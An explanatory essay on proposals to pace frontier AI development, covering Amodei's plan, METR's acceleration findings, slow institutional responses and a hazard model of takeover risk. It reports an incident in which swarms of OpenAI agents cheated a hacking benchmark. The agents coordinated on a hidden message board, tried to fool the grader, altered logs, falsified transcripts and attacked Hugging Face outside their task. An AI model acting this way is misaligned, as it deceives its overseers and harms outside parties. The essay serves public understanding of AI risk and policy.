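# Pacing the Singularity: Could AI Progress Be Held to a Speed That Human Institutions Can Absorb?

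## What pacing means and how the proposal arose

Pacing is the proposal that AI companies and governments limit how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping progress. Its supporters want time for adaptation, meaning changes in law, institutions, defences, skills and habits that reduce the harm a given level of capability can do. Until 2026 this was a minority view in the industry. By that autumn, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had asked the US government for the means to pace AI development, and the head of one company had published a plan for doing so.

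The worry behind the proposal predates the technology. In the 1960s the writer Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" for the disorientation people feel when change overtakes them. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, described a coming "Singularity", an era in which progress becomes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In the debate over pacing, "Singularity" means a period in which machines improve machines so quickly that people can no longer foresee or steer the change.

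That definition compares the speed of machines with the speed of people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. He noted that over four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

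### Training, running and self-improvement

A developer makes a model by training it. In pre-training, software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training a leading model uses a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for weeks or months. Running the finished model, for customers or the company's own staff, is called inference. Training and inference use the same stock of chips, so a company that serves more customers has fewer left for training its next model.

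The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems, released or not, and the few companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies increasingly use their own models to do research. This process, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work that produces their successors, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes it as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the far end, which he calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, which builds another, and no human intervenes in or understands the process. He writes that no model can do this yet, though one may be able to soon.

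Pacing matters more as developers move along this spectrum. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's argument for why. When people did the research, they worked slowly enough to leave gaps between models, which gave others time to probe the new model, design better tests and harden their computer systems. Once models do the research, those gaps shrink, and pacing would restore them artificially.

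### A speed limit, a pause and a ban

A pause stops AI progress for a time. A ban forbids any advance past a set level. Steering changes which systems developers build, for example by favouring designs that people can inspect, and may leave the speed unchanged. Amodei wants both steering and slowing.

A made-up example shows how the limits differ. Suppose one scale could measure capability, and the most capable models score zero today. With no limit, the top score rises by 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, because each generation of models speeds up work on the next. The three limits to compare with this are a six-month pause at the start, a cap of 10 points a year, and a ban on anything above 30 points.

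| Level reached | No limit | Six-month pause | Cap of 10 points a year | Ban above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 year | 1.5 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 30 points | 2 years | 2.5 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 70 points | 3 years | 3.5 years | 7 years | never |

Under a constant cap *c*, the frontier reaches level *L* after *L/c* years. If it would have arrived after *T(L)* years without the cap, the delay is *L/c − T(L)*, which is zero at 10 points, one year at 30 and four years at 70. The cap delays progress without limiting how far it eventually goes, and it has no effect until progress accelerates. The pause delays every level by half a year, but society gets only one year between 30 and 70 points, compared with four under the cap. This assumes developers resume where they left off. If they stockpile chips and ideas during the pause, they will advance faster afterwards.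 Nobody has a scale that measures progress in such points, and one sympathetic commenter quoted by thezvi admitted to having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

Supporters also mean different things by "slow". Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, or at least not one that nobody can switch off. The policy writer Dean W. Ball means a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. On that reading, pacing would not slow progress below its present rate and would only limit an acceleration that has not yet fully happened. Someone who thinks safeguards are already inadequate for today's models will want a lower limit.

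### Slower development, slower release

A company can slow development by training its next model later, with fewer chips, or with less help from its current models. It can slow release by withholding a finished model from customers. Governments can slow diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across the economy, for instance by restricting how hospitals or schools may use it. Most supporters of pacing don't want to slow diffusion; according to thezvi, almost everyone who signed the July 2026 statement wants better chatbots, medicine and science.

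Withholding a model from release keeps it from criminals and gives defenders time to prepare. It does not by itself slow progress at the frontier, because a company can use an unreleased model to help develop its successor.

Anthropic took steps to slow both development and release in the autumn of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also held back the full internal deployment of one model, which can slow development too because staff use existing models in their research. On 30 November Amodei added a waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. He recommended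 that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### From the pause letter to the July statement

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Over 50,000 people signed within two months, but no pause followed. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". They wanted to give developers a justification for being cautious, push regulators to act and get the public's attention. The sample is small and self-selected,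 but it suggests that the letter was more than a failed attempt at a pause, since many of these signatories meant it as a warning. One of them, Benjamin Kuipers, also pointed out that companies did not trust one another to stop, which became the starting point of the next statement.

That statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, and this time the signatories worked at the companies in question. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), 1,171 a day later, and 1,386 by 19 September. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

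The signatories' one request is that the US government support international work on the technical and political tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They reason that companies may be close to automating AI research, that society may then need more time, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The tools for slowing everyone together do not exist, so someone has to build them first. Some signatories attached conditions. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

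### Amodei's plan

Six weeks later Amodei went further and argued for slowing down immediately. His essay came out on 12 September, days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Gibson (2026) notes in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI had also just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards.

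Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Alignment research, the effort to make models reliably pursue what people intend, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Present models show the behaviour that researchers need to study. If a slowdown gave alignment researchers even a year or two before models reach critical capabilities, he argues, they could use it to reduce the danger greatly.

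Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the need for pacing. One was recursive self-improvement, which he says has driven much faster progress since roughly the summer of 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since measured an acceleration at Anthropic. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to the task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to break into the program that graded its work. The damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The case for acting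 at once depends heavily on this forecast, which comes from one informed person.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervision offers a precedent. Anthropic committed to this step alone and at once.
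2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

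ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises the later parts of the essay, which rank possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

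He also limits his own proposal, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because beyond that, unpaced Chinese projects would pull ahead. How long they can slow down therefore depends on catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It also depends on leakage, the flow of methods and model abilities to followers through publication, copying or theft.

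In his November follow-up, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits of models, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to stop developers before they reach full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then, the White House had reached an accord with the industry in which it advocated steps similar to his first one.

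### First reactions

The endorsements came within nine hours, and none specified a speed for AI progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns a frontier lab, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon. According to ABC News, he also promised to accept embedded evaluators and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

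David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies being regulated. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts the companies, but he welcomes regulation. He asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's objection is about who should control the pace, and it leaves the case for slowing down intact. Embedded evaluators partly answer it by letting outsiders check a company's conduct, but they do not settle who sets the pace.

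Others thought pacing was too weak. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders had already written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they pause, reminding them of their companies' past promises to stop if safeguards fell behind. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei, he said, was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day waiting period came out, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the proposed speed from 50 to 85 km/h. He estimated that if six generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control, the wait would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. The six is a guess, and he suspects it is too high. On the same guess, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends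 for legislation would add 360 to 540 days.

### What must hold for pacing to work

Pacing can reduce the danger only under these conditions:

1. AI capabilities advance faster than institutions can respond, so that there is a gap to close.
2. Safety researchers can turn extra months into lower risk.
3. Legislatures, agencies and employers use the time, or find ways to move faster themselves.
4. The cures, income and other benefits that people lose by waiting are worth less than the harm they avoid.
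5. Someone can choose a sensible speed while the dangers are still partly unknown.
6. The chosen brake slows the developer's progress, including progress on models it never releases.
7. Companies keep to the limit even when each could gain by breaking it.
8. The country that slows down has a large enough lead to spend.
9. For any slowdown longer than that lead, rival states can check each other's compliance and respond in time if one of them cheats.

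## How fast AI moves and how fast institutions respond

Pacing AI makes sense only if its capabilities advance faster than people and institutions can respond. Researchers measure AI progress by test scores and human responses by how many months or years they come after a problem, so any comparison is rough. The comparison still shows a clear gap in some areas and little sign of one in others.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

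The best evidence on how fast frontier AI is advancing comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Evaluators spent more than eleven weeks there for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

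METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. METR found that index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

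Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate. People outside the companies may therefore notice an acceleration late.

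METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI working fully on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern for anyone who wants to slow frontier AI development. But the public can see only the benchmark index and has to trust METR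 that the rest of the evidence supports its conclusion.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Most of METR's baseline period falls after that change, so if both findings hold, Anthropic's doubling comes on top of an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Much of the work that institutions do is of this kind, such as settling a dispute or advising a minister.

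AI capabilities are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on METR's tests of public models. A speed limit would depend on such measurements.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

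A model's effective compute *E* is its training compute *C* times a multiplier *M* for how well the developer's methods use that compute, so *E = M × C*. The growth rate of *E* is the sum of the growth rates of *M* and *C*. If *M* used to supply a share *s* of the growth and *C* grows as before, *M* must grow *(1 + s)/s* times as fast to double total growth. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds, which matches Cotra's range.

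Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in *M*. She widens the range for *M* to between 2 and 3 because AI may not explain all of the acceleration, and gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

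The result depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of one half. The range of 4 to 9 would fall to about 3 to 5 with an exponent of two thirds and rise to between 8 and 27 with an exponent of one third. Even the low figures leave a large difference between the two sides. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. A legislature that takes a year over a bill would then face two years of AI progress at the earlier pace, produced by people who had done ten years of work.

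Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation is based on about one year of faster progress, and the bottleneck analysis that might confirm or refute it has been redacted.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for progress that AI has greatly accelerated. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in a single year, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

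On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The filing does not specify which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company selling shares has a reason to make its progress look fast, but it also faces legal liability for misleading investors. The statement is best read as a serious forecast that outsiders cannot check.

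The filing's history also shows how late a developer can learn that its progress has accelerated. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required 2. Months later, experts with full access to the data still disagreed about whether the models had crossed the threshold in July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

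### Laws, elections and careers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers, and the dates of those laws are a first measure of how fast institutions respond. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois adds annual independent audits, which no state law had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

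| Law | Signed | In force | Wait after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | about 12 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | about 5 months; at least 17 months for audits |

Legislators introduced the California bill in January 2025 and the New York bill that March. California's took effect about 12 months after it was introduced, and New York's will take effect after about 22. California's process took almost two years if counted from February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed that September.

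One leading scenario assumes an 18-month takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If such a takeoff had begun the day the governor of Illinois signed the law, it would have been over, or nearly over, before the first audit. However, much of this delay is a choice. Lawmakers often postpone a duty to give companies time to prepare, and California's law shows that three months can be enough for simpler duties. The dates therefore reflect how fast legislatures have acted without an emergency, and they may be able to act much faster.

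Elections have a more rigid timetable. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four, while a British parliament can last five. An 18-month takeoff could begin and end between two congressional elections, so voters couldn't vote on how their representatives had handled it until it was over.

Education is slower still. A student who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2022 enrolled before ChatGPT existed and graduated in 2026. In the United States, a doctor trains for at least seven years after a first degree. Someone choosing a profession now has to guess what AI will be able to do far into the 2030s.

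Workers who have lost their jobs can take longer than any of these to recover. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms had long-term losses averaging 25% of their earnings a year. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment and incomes in the American areas that competed most with Chinese imports were still depressed in 2019, although the shock had stopped growing around 2010. Few people moved away except immigrants and those aged 25 to 39, and many of those who lost their jobs stopped working altogether. These studies show that labour markets can take a decade or more to adjust, even when the cause has stopped getting worse. Neither concerns AI, which could affect many regions at once and could also create work in them.

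### A century in a decade

These delays occurred while technology as a whole moved at its usual pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse imagine it moving ten times faster, so that the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all take place in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

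If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, people would make the same decisions, only faster. The danger comes when some things speed up more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. More generally, if technology speeds up by a factor *k* and decision-making by a factor *m*, the time available to think about each development shrinks by a factor of *k/m*. When *k* is 10 and *m* is 1, a waking day of 1,000 minutes becomes 100 minutes. If AI advisers or better procedures made decisions twice as fast, it would be 200 minutes.

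Some parts of *m* are hard to raise because people need time to learn, argue and come to trust one another, and many institutions work to fixed schedules. For example, before the United States approved its first COVID-19 vaccine, a key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the manufacturer announced the trial results, even though officials were trying to hurry and thousands of people were dying each week. The delay may have been because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

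*k* might reach 10 because AI could add greatly to the world's research effort. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, that effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They argue that once the AI total rivals the human one, overall research effort and technology would both grow much faster. They expect large differences between fields, with mathematics and computer science possibly advancing quickly while slow or expensive experiments hold back drug development and particle physics.

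METR's estimate supports only the first step of this argument, because it concerns the speed of AI progress at one developer. A doubling there need not double the speed of progress in medicine or energy technology. In the thought experiment, more than research speeds up. Reaching the moon in 1929 would also require factories to build rockets ten times faster, and the United Nations could form within months only if diplomats worked faster too. Whether businesses and governments would adopt inventions as fast as AI produced them is a separate question.

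### Is there a maximum rate of absorption?

Nardo makes the stronger claim that an economy can absorb change only up to a maximum rate. If so, a regulator could in principle find that rate and hold AI progress below it.

The speed that institutions can absorb is easiest to define precisely for jobs. Suppose AI eliminates *D* jobs a year, and employers and training schemes can place at most *M* displaced workers a year. In this simple model, *M* is the maximum rate of job loss that institutions can absorb. If *D* is less than *M*, the number of people between jobs settles at about *D* times the length of the average job search in years. If *D* exceeds *M*, that number grows by *D − M* every year. For example, if AI eliminated 3 million jobs a year and only 2 million workers could be placed, the number of people between jobs would grow by 1 million a year.

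Finding *M* in a real economy is much harder. American employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month (Bureau of Labor Statistics), and the country copes. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) attributes the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011 to Chinese imports. That is less than two months of ordinary layoffs, spread over twelve years, yet it did lasting damage. The comparison is rough because it sets gross layoffs against a net loss of jobs, but it suggests the national total matters less than whether the losses fall on the same towns and trades, and whether similar work remains nearby.

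*M* would also change over time. It rises when demand is strong or colleges add places, and it falls if AI can do the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise have taken. Economists might estimate it for one occupation in one region by tracking how many people find comparable work, but by then the damage would already have begun. Nardo's claim is plausible as a warning that adjustment has limits, but nobody has a number that could serve as a speed limit for the economy, let alone for AI models.

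The claim also raises a problem for supporters of pacing. If hospitals, banks and factories can adopt AI only at a limited rate, they may adopt it at that rate however quickly developers improve their models.

### The case that society is already paced

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four processes that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of the technology as more people and organizations adopt it, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws if the technology is disruptive.

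Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the other stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides presented at the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the gap between a capable model and a useful product, since tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it will help anyone. His historical example is the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit at first. The large gains came when owners redesigned buildings and reorganised work around electric power, which took decades. On this view, the economic effects of AI will also unfold over decades, with time for laws and careers to change.

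In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to recursive self-improvement. They say that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. A clinical trial that needs two years of observation would still take two years with a better model, and the model would still need permission to run a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know what lies beyond the more advanced AI they describe, and they accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revision.

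The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is fair, since slow early adoption is compatible with a later surge, but it does not show that a surge will come. That would require evidence that AI is removing the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by rewriting old software or reorganising a company's work.

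Programming is the best place to look for such evidence. The major AI companies handed most of their coding to models within about four years, far faster than factories adopted electric motors. But programmers can install a new tool in minutes and test its output at once, and these companies know the technology better than anyone. A hospital has to connect a tool to patient records, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators and insurers. The brake Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore likely to be strong in medicine and weaker in office work done on a screen.

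### Harms that do not wait for diffusion

Gradual adoption gives the most protection against harms that depend on widespread use. If accountants lose their jobs because thousands of firms buy AI systems, the losses can't happen faster than the purchases. Governments can track the losses as they grow and respond sector by sector. Slowing frontier AI development would add some protection, especially if adoption became much easier, but limiting capabilities would also affect many uses of AI unrelated to accounting.

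Slow adoption by ordinary businesses does not hold back misuse, which may take only a few users. A criminal can use a new model to break into computers without going through procurement or getting a licence, and the victims need not have adopted AI themselves. Slow adoption can even make the harm worse, since a hospital may take months to install defences against an attack that a criminal learned in a day. Attackers do face obstacles of their own, such as the materials and practical skill still needed to build a biological weapon.

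Loss of control inside a laboratory can happen before diffusion begins, because a developer is the first user of its own models. The swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside targets during a test, so the attack did not depend on any customer buying anything. A laboratory can also apply the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, by restricting what a model may access and having staff monitor it. But the company that wants faster research also decides how tight those limits are.

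## What extra time buys in safety

Delaying more capable AI lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people learn to make AI safer in the meantime. Amodei thinks they now can, because alignment researchers have "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in today's models. Carlsmith (2026) adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that time would matter even if AIs did most of this research. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but AIs would also need time to finish the work before developers built the next generation of models.

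### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The incident that helped change Amodei's mind about pacing happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. ExploitGym's designers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness offered no way in.

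METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. The agents installed software from a shared server, and some with impossible tasks noticed traces that others had left there. On 8 July one of them started a message board by creating folders in the server's cache. About 1,200 agents used it, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

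Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. That would have been enough to cheat, but they wrongly inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the grader would also read their transcripts to check how they got the flag. They looked for ways to fool it, such as replacing the target program, altering their own logs or tampering with the grading. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 of them took part, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

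Researchers had no material like this in 2023. METR's team could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and trace how a search for a way to cheat grew into an attack on another company. But the work was slow, and the three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of the agents' project, but it was the name of the agent that coordinated the others. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Cotra, one of the investigators, warned that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory" (Defense One, 2026).

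Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the HuggingFace incident by slowing frontier development and using the extra time to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI also said that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT. That is some reassurance for customers, but it is weaker evidence about the danger inside a laboratory, where staff run models in many other set-ups, as they did in this incident.

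The incident makes it plausible that safety research has become more productive, but it doesn't show how much risk a month of that research removes.

### State risk, step risk and safety knowledge

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model around that missing figure. The model covers the takeoff period, from fully automated software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. Capability rises from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

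The model tracks the hazard, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet:

*hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)*

Here *h* is state risk, the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk, *k*, is the danger of each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Step risk adds *k* times *v* to each month's danger, where *v* is the speed at which capability rises. Both risks grow with capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk in 2014.

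*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning, understanding and testing models. It reduces both kinds of risk in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is *1 − e^(−H)*. For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.386 means a probability of 75%.

A made-up example shows why slowing down isn't enough. Suppose a developer needs ten months to reach some capability level, with a state risk of 0.01 a month and a total step risk of 0.10. The cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.20, or a probability of 18%. At half the speed, the developer takes twenty months, so the accumulated state risk doubles while the step risk stays the same. The cumulative hazard rises to 0.30 and the probability to 26%. Slowing down lowers the overall risk only if the extra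 research cuts the average hazard along the slower path by more than a third. If it cuts the hazard by half, the total falls to 0.15 and the probability to 14%.

In Gan's main scenario, too, a limit on research compute that stretched the takeoff from 18 to 30 months would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

A full pause behaves differently, because chips keep accumulating while the developer waits. When the developer resumes, it passes through the most dangerous levels faster. If safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would still lower the probability by 4.7 points, while one that began after month 12.8 would raise it. The benefit of an early pause depends on step risk rising only in proportion to speed. If very fast advances are disproportionately dangerous, the accumulated chips could make matters worse.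 Carlsmith lists such an "overhang" among the ways restraint can backfire.

### A 12-month pause

Gan's main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offers its numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. In the example, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, that chance would fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

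Gan applies that system to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual rate and the developer's stock of chips does not grow. Each month of research adds 0.0861 to *S*, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. After 12 months *S* is 1.03 higher, so the later hazard is *e^(−1.03)*, or 0.356, times what it would have been without the pause. The pause also adds a little exposure to the first model, which is still fairly safe.

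| | Full speed | 12-month pause first |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard while waiting | 0 | 0.018 |
| Hazard during development | 1.386 | 0.493 |
| Cumulative hazard | 1.386 | 0.511 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 40% |

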